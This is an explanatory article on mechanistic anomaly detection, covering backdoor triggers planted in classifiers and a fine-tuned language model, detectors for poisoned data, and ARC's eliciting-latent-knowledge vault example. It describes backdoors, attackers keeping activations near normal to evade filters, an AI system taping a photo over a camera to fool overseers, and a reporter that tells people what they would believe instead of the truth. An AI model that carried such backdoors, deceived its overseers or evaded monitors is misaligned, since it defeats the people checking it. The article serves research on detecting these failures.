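# Mechanistic anomaly detection: from unusual inputs to unusual reasons

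## What counts as an anomaly: the input, the output or the reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) monitors a neural network and flags an output when the network reaches it by a different internal process than the one it follows on data known to be normal, even if the output itself looks fine. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, proposed the idea in 2022. Its founder, Paul Christiano, explained it in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu. The motivating example is a camera that shows a diamond in a vault, either because the diamond is still there or because someone has tampered with the camera.

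Plain anomaly detection comes from statistics and is decades older than mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the search for inputs that differ markedly from the other data points, and separates it from out-of-distribution detection, a younger field concerned with whether an input comes from a different source than the data a model learned from. Both fields define an anomaly by the data, whereas MAD defines it by what a particular model did with the data, so the same picture can be an anomaly for one network and normal for another.

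### One label, two routes

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, illustrate the problem with an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into classes. It labels a normal photograph of an airplane "airplane" because some part of the network responds to features like wings. But suppose somebody slipped doctored pictures into the training data, each with a small checkerboard patch and the label "airplane". The network can then learn to output "airplane" based on the patch alone. It would then label a frog with a checkerboard in the corner "airplane", perhaps as confidently as it would a real airplane.

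The planted behaviour is called a *backdoor*, and the patch is its *trigger*. The classifier works correctly on pictures without the trigger, so ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss the backdoor.

One way to catch the frog is to look for an unusual input, a picture unlike the training pictures. Another is to look for an unusual output, such as a label that hardly ever occurs or one that the network gives with little confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used low confidence as their warning sign. The third option is to check whether the network got from the picture to the label in the usual way, regardless of how either looks. Some made-up cases show how much the results of these checks can differ.

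| Picture | Input | Output | Internal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of an airplane | usual | "airplane", confident | usual (wings) |
| Cartoon of an airplane | unusual | "airplane", confident | usual (wings) |
| Airplane half hidden by cloud | usual | "airplane", hesitant | usual (wings) |
| Frog with the patch | slightly unusual | "airplane", confident | unusual (patch) |
| Airplane with the patch | slightly unusual | "airplane", confident and correct | partly or wholly unusual |

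An input detector might notice a crude checkerboard, but other triggers are much harder to spot. Keenan and colleagues also *fine-tuned* a language model, meaning they continued training a finished model on a smaller, more specific dataset. The model then answered requests helpfully unless a short biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer, in which case it replied with a hostile sentence. A prompt from a software engineer is ordinary, and the reply is odd only because the researchers chose one that is easy to recognise. If a backdoor produced slightly worse advice instead, neither the input nor the output would look strange.

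Christiano points out that a model can behave anomalously on an innocuous input and normally on an outlier. For example, the tiles in an undoctored photograph of a frog on a chequered kitchen floor may activate the part of the network that learned the patch. An experiment by Li and colleagues comes close to illustrating the second case. They trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, which were not in its training data. The final features it computed for the dogs overlapped heavily with those for the cats, so the network handled these outliers much as it handled cats, at least as far as those features go.

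Academic work on out-of-distribution detection contains a similar complaint about unusual inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found that moderately brightening the images shown to a classifier lowered its accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. If those images count as out of distribution, a detector that rejects them all discards about four correct answers for every wrong one. It also lets through ordinary-looking images that the classifier gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues conclude that a monitor should detect errors directly, rejecting exactly those inputs for which $f(x) \neq \Omega(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ is the true one.

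That is an improvement if one cares about errors, but it still differs from Christiano's target. A network can mistake a blurry frog for a bird by its usual process, which is an error but not a mechanistic anomaly. The airplane with the patch is the reverse case. Its label is right, so a perfect error detector would not flag it, although the network may have ignored the wings. This matters because a process that labels one picture correctly can make a disastrous error on the next.

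How anomalous is the airplane with the patch, given that the wings are there too? ARC's abstract statement of the problem treats this as a matter of degree. Take a function $f$ that turns each input into a number, such as the network's score for "airplane", and a set $D$ of normal inputs on which that number varies around its average $\mathbb{E}[f]$. For a new input $x^*$, the question is how much of the deviation

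$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the same reasons that make $f$ vary on $D$, and how much from new ones. If wings account for most of the high score, the picture is mostly normal.

All of this depends on what counts as a different reason. Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels (2024), in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, say that there is no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a detector may not need a deep description of what each mechanism does, but it does need to tell confidently where one mechanism ends and another begins, and current tools for taking networks apart do not make that possible. Experimenters have mostly avoided the problem by building cases, like the checkerboard, where almost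 everyone would agree that the mechanism is different.

### Looking inside the network

A neural network computes in stages called *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts), and passes a new list to the next layer. The lists the network computes for a particular input are called *activations*. The weights stay the same from one picture to the next while the activations change, so activations are the obvious place to look for signs that the network processed this picture differently.

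The numbers represent different things at different layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early study of image networks by Zeiler and Fergus (2014), in which the first layers detected edges and later ones responded to increasingly complex patterns. A wing is a more complex pattern than a checkerboard, so the two routes to "airplane" might look very different in one layer and nearly identical in the last, where both produce the same label. The choice of which layer to watch therefore matters when building a detector.

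Researchers often read activations with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the activations of one layer while the network is left unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the simplest kind, the linear probe, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, giving a score $w^\top x$ for an activation vector $x$. They found that linear probes could separate classes more easily at deeper layers. A text has one activation vector for each position, and the basic probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) averages the scores over all positions.

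A probe shows that a layer contains some information, but not that the network uses it, and Barez and colleagues warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from presence alone. In the airplane picture with the patch, a probe for wings would probably still detect them, even if the patch determined the label. Probes also normally need labelled examples of what they are meant to detect, and none exist for an anomaly that nobody has seen yet.

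The name of the field invites a misunderstanding at this point. It is easy to read "mechanistic anomaly detection" as the detection of anomalies by mechanistic means, in other words by looking inside the network. Erik Jenner, who works on the experimental side, reads it as "[mechanistic anomaly] detection": the anomaly is mechanistic, whatever means one uses to detect it. On this reading, a method that looks inside a network only to find out whether a picture is unlike the training pictures is still doing out-of-distribution detection. Conversely, a method that never touches the activations can count as MAD if it picks out the cases where the network took an unusual route. In practice the line is blurry, since many experiments take a detector from the first group and test whether it happens to do the second job. (Statisticians who study causal models also use the term for something else.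 In *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) a mechanistic anomaly is a change in the process that generates the data, with no neural network under suspicion.)

### What the detector gets to see

A detector learns what is normal from *trusted data*, which are inputs on which its users assume the model behaves normally. For the classifier, these might be a few hundred photographs the users took themselves. *Untrusted data* are all other inputs, such as pictures strangers upload. Some are normal and some may be anomalous, but they aren't labeled. As Jenner and colleagues note, with such labels the task would become ordinary supervised learning, where one trains a classifier on examples of both kinds.

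In the trusted set, the reasons behind the answers have to be trustworthy as well as the answers themselves. If a few airplanes with patches get into the set, every label is still correct, but the detector will treat the patch as normal. Keenan and colleagues list the need for such a set as a limitation of their method.

In return, users don't have to guess what the anomaly will look like. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) see this as the key difference from most work on backdoors, which typically assumes that a rare codeword or pattern in the input causes the bad behaviour.

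Detectors work in one of two settings. In *online* detection, the detector has only the trusted data for reference and must judge each new input as it arrives. In *offline* detection, it gets a batch of unlabelled inputs and can compare them before judging any. According to Johnston and colleagues, offline detection suits situations where some bad outputs are tolerable and the aim is to reduce them over time, while online detection is for cases where even the first bad output must be caught.

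The offline setting should be easier, because a hundred frogs with the same patch form a cluster, which a single frog cannot. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group where Johnston and Belrose work, points out that this advantage depends on the anomalies having something in common. If there are more kinds of anomaly than examples, each one is new and the batch helps much less.

*Distribution shift* is a systematic difference between the data used to fit a system and the data it receives later. Li and colleagues give the example of medical images from different machines and hospitals. Some shifts leave the right answer unchanged, as when photographs give way to cartoons, and others introduce classes that were absent from the original data. For MAD, the difficult shift is between trusted and untrusted data. If all the trusted photographs date from summer, the first airplane in snow will produce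 somewhat unfamiliar activations, and a detector may flag it even though the network recognised the wings as usual. This is hard to avoid by collecting better data, because the cases that people can vouch for tend to be the easy ones. EleutherAI deliberately included this difficulty in its experiments by fitting detectors to easy questions and testing them on hard ones.

### Scoring the detectors

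Most detectors give each input an *anomaly score*, with higher numbers meaning more suspicious. To act on the scores, someone has to choose a threshold, and a lower threshold catches more anomalies but also raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. As Hendrycks and Gimpel note, the area under it is the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one.

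Suppose three normal pictures score 1, 2 and 4, and two anomalous ones score 3 and 5. There are 3 × 2 = 6 ways to pair a normal picture with an anomalous one. The anomalous picture with score 5 scores higher than all three normal ones, and the one with score 3 scores higher than two of them. The anomalous picture therefore has the higher score in 5 of the 6 pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Flagging everything above 2.5 catches both anomalies with one false alarm. Raising the threshold to 4.5 avoids the false alarm but misses an anomaly.

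An AUROC of 1 means perfect ordering, and guessing gets 0.5. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale, which they call debatable, on which 0.8 to 0.9 is good and anything above 0.9 is excellent. Li and colleagues tried to pick out the dogs in their experiment by measuring how far the network's features lay from those of its training classes, and got 0.537.

Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that the AUROC is not ideal when one class is much more common than the other, as happens when anomalies are rare. A detector that catches 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs can have an AUROC above 0.95. But if one input in ten thousand is anomalous, a million inputs contain 100 anomalies, and the detector catches 90 of them but also raises roughly 50,000 false alarms.

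## 2016 to 2021: detectors for unusual inputs

AI safety researchers were concerned about unusual inputs well before mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and three others, listed inputs that stop resembling the training data among its problems. Hendrycks and Gimpel cited it a few months later as a motive for their detector. They worried about classifiers that fail silently, such as a medical model that gives a confident diagnosis when it should call in a doctor. In 2021 a second research agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, with Hendrycks as first author, grouped anomaly detection with the search for backdoors and other hidden behaviour under the heading of monitoring. By then researchers had developed separate methods for the two problems, and MAD researchers drew on both.

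### Low confidence as a warning

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector uses only the largest of these probabilities, the *maximum softmax probability*, and flags an input as suspicious when this value is low. The classifier already computes it, so the detector needs almost no extra computation. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection".

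The probabilities are a poor measure of confidence at face value, because the exponential exaggerates differences between logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the top class 67%, and doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 gives it 87%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, it gave its top digit an average probability of 91%. The detector can still work if real digits get higher probabilities, and they mostly did, with an AUROC of 0.90 for digits against noise. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the AUROC against pictures of scenes was 0.95. Inputs closer to the training data were harder to detect. For a program that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on blogs, which read more like newspapers.

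The frog with the checkerboard patch would get past this detector, because its "airplane" label comes with high confidence.

The output also leaves out much of what the network computed. *CORE* (2026) describes this as a blind spot shared by all scores of this type. The logits are $\ell = Wz$, where $z$ is the vector of activations in the previous layer and $W$ is a matrix of weights. Any part of $z$ that $W$ maps to zero does not affect the logits. If a network turns 512 activations into ten logits, the activations can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting the output.

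Li and colleagues describe two ways in which a network's confidence is a misleading sign of whether a picture is unfamiliar. Many photographs in ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand classes, contain several objects, so low confidence is reasonable even though the photographs are normal. Confidence scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the thousand classes, as about normal pictures. Across 14 networks, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal pictures, detectors using scores of this kind accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average.

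### Distance from normal activations

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, detected unusual inputs from the network's activations rather than its output probabilities. They called the output space "label-overfitted", because a network can be highly confident about an input far from anything in its training data.

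Their method first averages the activation vectors $f(x)$ of all training pictures in a class $c$, which gives a class mean $\mu_c$. It then computes a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how much each activation varies around its class mean and which activations vary together. A new picture $x$ gets the score

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

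Without the minus sign, the expression is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The maximum therefore comes from the nearest class, and a picture far from every class gets a very negative score.

A small example shows what $\Sigma^{-1}$ does. Take two activations, one that responds to wings and one that responds to tail fins, and shift them so that both average 0 over normal airplanes. Let each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9, because photographs that show the wings clearly usually show the tail as well. Then

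$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The point (2, 2) is a picture with strong signs of both wings and tail, and (2, −2) is one with strong signs of wings and almost none of a tail. In ordinary distance both lie $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are

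$$\frac{4 + 4 - 7.2}{0.19} \approx 4.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{4 + 4 + 7.2}{0.19} = 80,$$

so the distances themselves are about 2.1 and 8.9. The normal data spread widely along the diagonal on which both activations rise together (variance 1.9) and hardly at all across it (variance 0.1). A step of 2.8 is therefore about two standard deviations in one direction and nearly nine in the other. Neither value in (2, −2) is remarkable by itself, and a detector that checked each activation separately would miss it.

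Lee and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds that the activations of a softmax classifier might well be Gaussian (follow a bell-shaped distribution). If the activations of every class are Gaussian with the same covariance, then the correct class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. But other distributions also produce softmax probabilities, so a softmax classifier's activations don't have to be Gaussian, and the assumption later turned out to fail for many networks.

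For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, the AUROC rose from 0.899 with the maximum softmax probability to 0.939 with the plain distance. Two additions raised it to 0.991. The first changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score before measuring the distance, which tends to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar pictures. The second takes a weighted sum of the distances at several layers, with weights fitted on validation examples. Early layers often gave better scores than the last one.

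The same score also detected *adversarial examples*, pictures with changes that people barely notice but that make a network give the wrong label. It detected 95.8% of those made by one type of attack, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier method, while accepting 95% of normal pictures. By 2018, then, researchers were already using activations to find problems that were hard to see in the input.

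For MAD, Johnston and colleagues simplified the method by dropping the classes. They computed a single mean and covariance for each layer from the trusted data and measured how far each new input lay from that mean. The results varied a lot between models and tasks. They describe their method as a version of a detector that Subedar and colleagues built for image models in 2019.

### Why the distance works for some networks and not others

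The Mahalanobis distance is still among the most effective detectors for large image classifiers, but its performance varies widely between networks. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested it on two ImageNet networks using the same unfamiliar pictures, again accepting 95% of normal ones. It missed 31.3% of the unfamiliar pictures with one network and 58.2% with the other, even though the second network was the better classifier.

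They traced the difference to the lengths of the activation vectors. If the Gaussian assumption held, vectors from the same class would have roughly the same length. In the second network, the lengths varied widely, both within classes and between them. Longer vectors got larger distances, whether or not the picture was familiar. A plain black image produces weak activations and so a short vector, which explains why the detector often missed inputs that should have been the easiest to catch.

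Their remedy is to divide each vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert_2}.$$

With this change, the second network missed 31.3% instead of 58.2%. Over 44 networks and five test sets, the average fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. The maximum softmax probability missed 52.7%, which seems slightly at odds with Li and colleagues' description of it in the same year as still highly competitive. The change helped all but three of the networks, and two of those three already had vectors of fairly even length.

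An average miss rate of 35% is still high, and even the best of the 44 networks missed 17.7%. In principle, a detector that discards the length must also miss any anomaly that shows up only in how strongly the network responds.

There is also no single best detector. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks that had the same architecture but were trained differently. Average detector performance improved with the network's accuracy up to about 76%, the level that standard training reaches, then declined slightly as more advanced training raised accuracy further. Some of the newer training techniques compress the activations, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. This affected detectors that look for specific activation patterns most, and those that use the geometry of the activations less. A detector validated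 on one model may therefore not work as well on another.

### Comparing a point with its neighbours

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that normal activations form a single cloud, or one cloud per class, all with the same shape. Trusted data may be lumpier. The *local outlier factor*, which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, assumes no overall shape and compares each point with its nearest neighbors.

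The first step is to find the $k$ nearest neighbours of a point, where $k$ is a number the user picks. The density around the point is roughly 1 divided by the average distance to those neighbours (the full definition also smooths out very small distances). The factor is then

$$\text{LOF} \approx \frac{\text{average density around the neighbours}}{\text{density around the point itself}}.$$

A value near 1 means the point is about as crowded as its surroundings, and a much higher value means it is much less crowded.

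Suppose the trusted photographs include airliners on a runway, which look alike and have activations about 0.1 apart, and stunt planes at an air show, which vary a lot and have activations about 2 apart. A new picture at a distance of 1 from the nearest runway photographs has density 1, while its neighbours have density 10, so its factor is 10. Another at a distance of 2 from the nearest air-show photographs has density 0.5, the same as its neighbours, so its factor is 1. Only the first picture is out of place, even though it is closer to its neighbours.

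Johnston and colleagues stored the activations of their whole trusted set to compute this factor for each new input. On their quirky language models, the factor had a correlation of 0.97 with the Mahalanobis distance, so the lumpiness may have mattered little there.

### Filters for poisoned training data

The detectors above compare new inputs with trusted data. People working on backdoors often had no trusted data, only a training set from an outside source into which an attacker might have put doctored pictures. Their filters look for the doctored pictures after training, so that one can delete them and retrain the model. This resembles offline detection, since the filter can compare all the suspect pictures with each other.

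Chen and colleagues proposed *activation clustering* in 2018. For all the training pictures with a given label, such as "airplane", it groups the activations in the last hidden layer into clusters. The real airplanes and the patched frogs should form separate clusters, because the network responds to different things in them. The paper *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) tests an attack against a version of this filter that deletes any cluster containing less than 35% of the pictures in its class. This rule relies on the doctored pictures being a minority, and it can throw out a harmless minority, such as the seaplanes in a collection of airliners.

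Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used a direction instead of clusters. For each label they take the activation vectors $R(x_i)$ from a late layer, subtract their mean $\bar R$, and find the direction $v$ in which the results vary most. Each picture then gets the score

$$\tau_i = \big( (R(x_i) - \bar R) \cdot v \big)^2.$$

They delete the pictures with the highest scores and train a new network from scratch on the rest. They delete one and a half times as many pictures as they think could be doctored.

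The vector $v$ should point towards the doctored pictures because their distance from the rest of the class adds variance in that direction. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the class sits at a distance $\Delta$ from the rest, the added variance is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$. With 5% of the pictures displaced by 10 units, that comes to 4.75. If the clean group has a lower variance than this in every direction, the displaced group determines $v$.

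In CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per class, 250 doctored pictures were enough to make a network mislabel more than 90% of test pictures containing the trigger, which was sometimes a single pixel. After filtering and retraining, the network's error rate on pictures with the trigger was within one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data.

The filter did not work on the raw pixels, because one grey pixel changes a photograph very little compared with the normal variation between photographs. But the pixel reliably predicts the label, so training amplifies its effect, and by the later layers the difference is large enough for the filter to detect.

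Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method must separate the two groups. If neither varies by more than $\sigma^2$ in any direction, it is enough that their means satisfy

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{doctored}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon$ = 5%, the means must be about 11 standard deviations apart, and for 1%, almost 25. The constants were not optimized, so the filter may work with smaller gaps. Still, the formula shows why rare anomalies are harder to detect with methods that rely on a group.

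### SPECTRE and the quantum entropy score

Spectral signatures can fail when clean pictures vary a lot for harmless reasons. Suppose clean airplanes have variance 1 in the direction of the patch, and the doctored pictures raise it to 5.75. If the size of the airplane in the picture produces a variance of 9 in another direction, $v$ will point in that direction, and the filter will delete the pictures with the largest and smallest airplanes.

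Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, dealt with this by rescaling the data first. They estimate the mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of the clean pictures and transform each activation vector $h_i$ into

$$\tilde h_i = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h_i - \hat\mu).$$

This step, called *whitening*, gives the clean pictures a variance of 1 in every direction. The size of the airplane no longer stands out, while the direction of the patch keeps its variance of 5.75. Since nobody knows which pictures are clean, the estimates have to come from *robust statistics*, methods that tolerate some corrupted data. With ordinary estimates from the whole class, the patch would no longer stand out, because whitening would give every direction a variance of exactly 1, including the patch's.

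The next step is the *quantum entropy score*. Let $\tilde\Sigma$ be the covariance of all the whitened vectors, clean and doctored together. For clean data alone it would be the identity matrix $I$, so $\tilde\Sigma - I$ contains the excess variance. The score is

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^{\top} Q\, \tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left( \frac{\alpha\,(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert \tilde\Sigma \rVert - 1} \right),$$

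where $\lVert \tilde\Sigma \rVert$ is the largest variance in any direction, $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and $\alpha$ is a setting. The matrix $Q$ gives each direction a weight that grows exponentially with its excess variance.

With only the two directions from the example, $\tilde\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries 5.75 and 1. A picture at (3, 0) deviates in the direction of the patch, while one at (0, 3) shows an airplane of unusual size.

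1. If $\alpha = 0$, both directions have weight 1 and both pictures score 9/2 = 4.5. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of directions.
2. If $\alpha = 4$, the weights are $e^4 \approx 54.6$ and 1, which add up to 55.6. The first picture scores 9 × 54.6 / 55.6 ≈ 8.8 and the second 9 / 55.6 ≈ 0.16.
3. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the top direction counts, and the score becomes $(v^{\top}\tilde h_i)^2$. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) analyses this case. It amounts to a spectral signature computed on whitened data.

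Values in between are useful when the doctored pictures deviate in more than one direction.

Johnston and colleagues adapted the score for offline MAD and reversed Hayase and colleagues' assumptions that anomalies are rare and that no trusted data exist. Trusted data make whitening easy, because the covariance can be computed directly from them. Any excess variance in the untrusted batch then points to something new, which could equally be a backdoor or an ordinary change in the inputs, such as snow.

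The simpler spectral method is also still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tunes it for models that process code. Every attack tested on these models succeeded completely, even with 1% of the training data poisoned. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes the method in the context of federated learning, where many parties train one model together without sharing their data.

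So researchers were looking inside networks for planted behaviour four years before Christiano proposed MAD. But their methods still turned each input into a point, represented by a list of numbers, and measured distances. They counted a point as anomalous if it was far from other points or in a small group away from the main one. A network's reason for its output matters to these methods only if it moves the point. Keenan and colleagues add that an attacker can deliberately keep the activations close to normal.

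### The 2025 critique and a partial reply

Li and colleagues argue that out-of-distribution detection with a trained classifier is misconceived, and that no adjustment to the scores will fix it. The detectors check whether the activations are atypical or the prediction is uncertain, when they should check whether the input comes from a different distribution. Classifier training does not favor features that would make the answers agree.

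To estimate how much of the error is unavoidable, they trained a linear classifier on activations from both normal and unfamiliar pictures, although a real detector would have no unfamiliar pictures to train on. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two on the harder test sets. For the largest network they tried, which was trained on internet-scale image data, the remaining error was above 5%. This only approximates the unavoidable error, since a nonlinear detector might do better.

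Much of the other error came from measuring distance in irrelevant directions. When Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the directions that best separated a particular set of unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones, its AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set made the detector worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what the anomalies will look like.

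They also found that describing the normal data more accurately can make detection worse. For one ImageNet network, detection improved steadily as they replaced the measured covariance with the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance. Lee and colleagues had found the opposite in 2018. The example with wings and tails suggests how both results can be right. The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to deviations along the diagonal, where normal data vary most, so it makes anomalies like (2, −2) easier to detect and anomalies like (2, 2) harder.

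The same thing can happen in one dimension. If normal data follow a bell curve centered on 0 and anomalies follow the same curve centered on 2, a perfect model of the normal data gives −2 and 2 the same score and has an AUROC of about 0.86. A terrible model, with its curve placed far to the left, ranks points by how far to the right they lie, which raises the AUROC to about 0.92.

Li and colleagues considered several remedies, including training the network to be uncertain about unfamiliar examples. This improved detection on most of their tests but lowered accuracy on altered versions of normal pictures by more than ten percentage points. Another remedy is to add a class for "anything else". They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice,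 which are more like porcupines.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), by an independent researcher, is the only direct response so far, and it supports the critique more than it disputes it. Balachandran got an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents, which means the detector rated the supposed anomalies as more normal than the normal data. The "anomalous" documents were memos, which were in both the network's training data and the data used to fit the detector. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the same detector scored 0.911. This kind of mistake is also easy to make when assembling trusted data for MAD.

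Such mistakes seem unlikely to explain the failures Li and colleagues reported, because Balachandran's contamination test flagged only one of 24 standard benchmark pairings, and that pairing was simply a hard one. In 19 settings without contamination, a classifier with access to the labels could separate normal from unfamiliar inputs with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it. For posts from one computer-hardware newsgroup, the AUROCs were 0.88 with labels and at most 0.60 without.

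Checking whether activations are atypical may be the wrong way to detect a different distribution, but it is closer to MAD's goal of detecting whether the network is doing something different. If a network handles a dog just as it handles a cat, an out-of-distribution detector should flag the dog, but a MAD detector perhaps should not. Irrelevant directions, however, are at least as much of a problem for MAD. Trusted data show how activations vary when the network works normally, but not which of thousands of directions would change if the network reached the same output for a different reason.

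## 2021 to 2022: eliciting latent knowledge and the normal reason

ARC arrived at MAD by working on how to get a model to honestly report what it knows when people can't check the answer, rather than by trying to improve these detectors. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out this problem, usually shortened to ELK, and explained why the obvious solutions could fail. ARC turned to anomaly detection a year later as a way around those failures.

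### The diamond in the vault

Their main example is a vault that contains a diamond, a camera, and many locks, traps and other devices operated by an AI system. The core of the system is a *predictor*, a network that predicts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions. The system tries out many sequences on the predictor, rates the predicted videos by how good they would look to a person, and carries out the sequence whose video has the best rating.

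Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of a sequence that ends with a photo of the diamond taped over the camera lens. The video looks perfect, and the system may well choose this sequence, because fooling a camera can be easier than stopping a thief. Mark Xu told the interviewer Daniel Filan in 2023 that the diamond always stands for a person who is happy, healthy and alive.

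More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, however capable the system becomes. They think it would be dangerous to depend on adding sensors faster than the system finds ways to fool them.

To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief has taken it, the predictor has to take the photo into account, so it must somehow compute that something is covering the lens. This is latent knowledge, information that shapes the prediction but can't be seen in it. An obvious way to get at it is to add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions like "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People would train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in cases they can't judge.

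Two very different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* looks up what the predictor has computed about the diamond and puts it in human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

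| What happens | Direct translator: still there? | Human simulator: still there? | Label from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | no | no | no |
| A crooked photo covers the lens | no | no | no |
| A flawless photo covers the lens | no | yes | yes (wrong) |

If the training data contain only cases like the first three, both reporters get every answer right, so nothing in training favours the honest one. If a case like the fourth is included with the wrong label, training favours the human simulator.

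### Attempts to rule out the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues search for a solution through a game in which a "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter and a "breaker" describes a case where it could go wrong. One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, think up tricks that would fool other people, and label the results. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would then get some answers wrong. But a reporter that simulates a much more thorough viewer could check for every trick a person could use, such as exploiting software flaws, and get every training case right. It would still miss a trick based on physics that no human knows.

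Another proposal is to penalise complex reporters. The direct translator may be simpler than the human simulator, because it can reuse what the predictor has already worked out instead of modelling how people think. But translation can get harder as the predictor grows, while the size of a model of human thinking depends only on people. If the predictor represents the world as individual atoms or fields, even "diamond" may need a long definition, and at some point the complexity penalty starts to favour the simulator.

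A third idea is to penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. Astral Codex Ten compares this to testing a Chinese translator with a recording that is secretly in Klingon. A translator who "translates" it easily is probably making things up. The breaker responds with a reporter that memorises what the real predictor looks like and gives nonsense answers when paired with any other. This reporter passes the test but still simulates humans when paired with the real predictor.

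ARC also offered a prize for outside proposals. Some of these tried to detect a human simulator by testing whether access to the reporter makes it easier to predict what people say. *ELK prize results* states that this test fails if the simulator is obfuscated, meaning so scrambled that access to it doesn't help with those predictions.

These counterexamples show that a bad reporter could pass, but not that training would produce one, and some of them are far-fetched. Someone who would accept a method that usually works might have stopped at one of the earlier proposals. Christiano wanted a solution that works even in the worst case, and he put the chance that one exists at perhaps 50%.

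### From consistent answers to reasons

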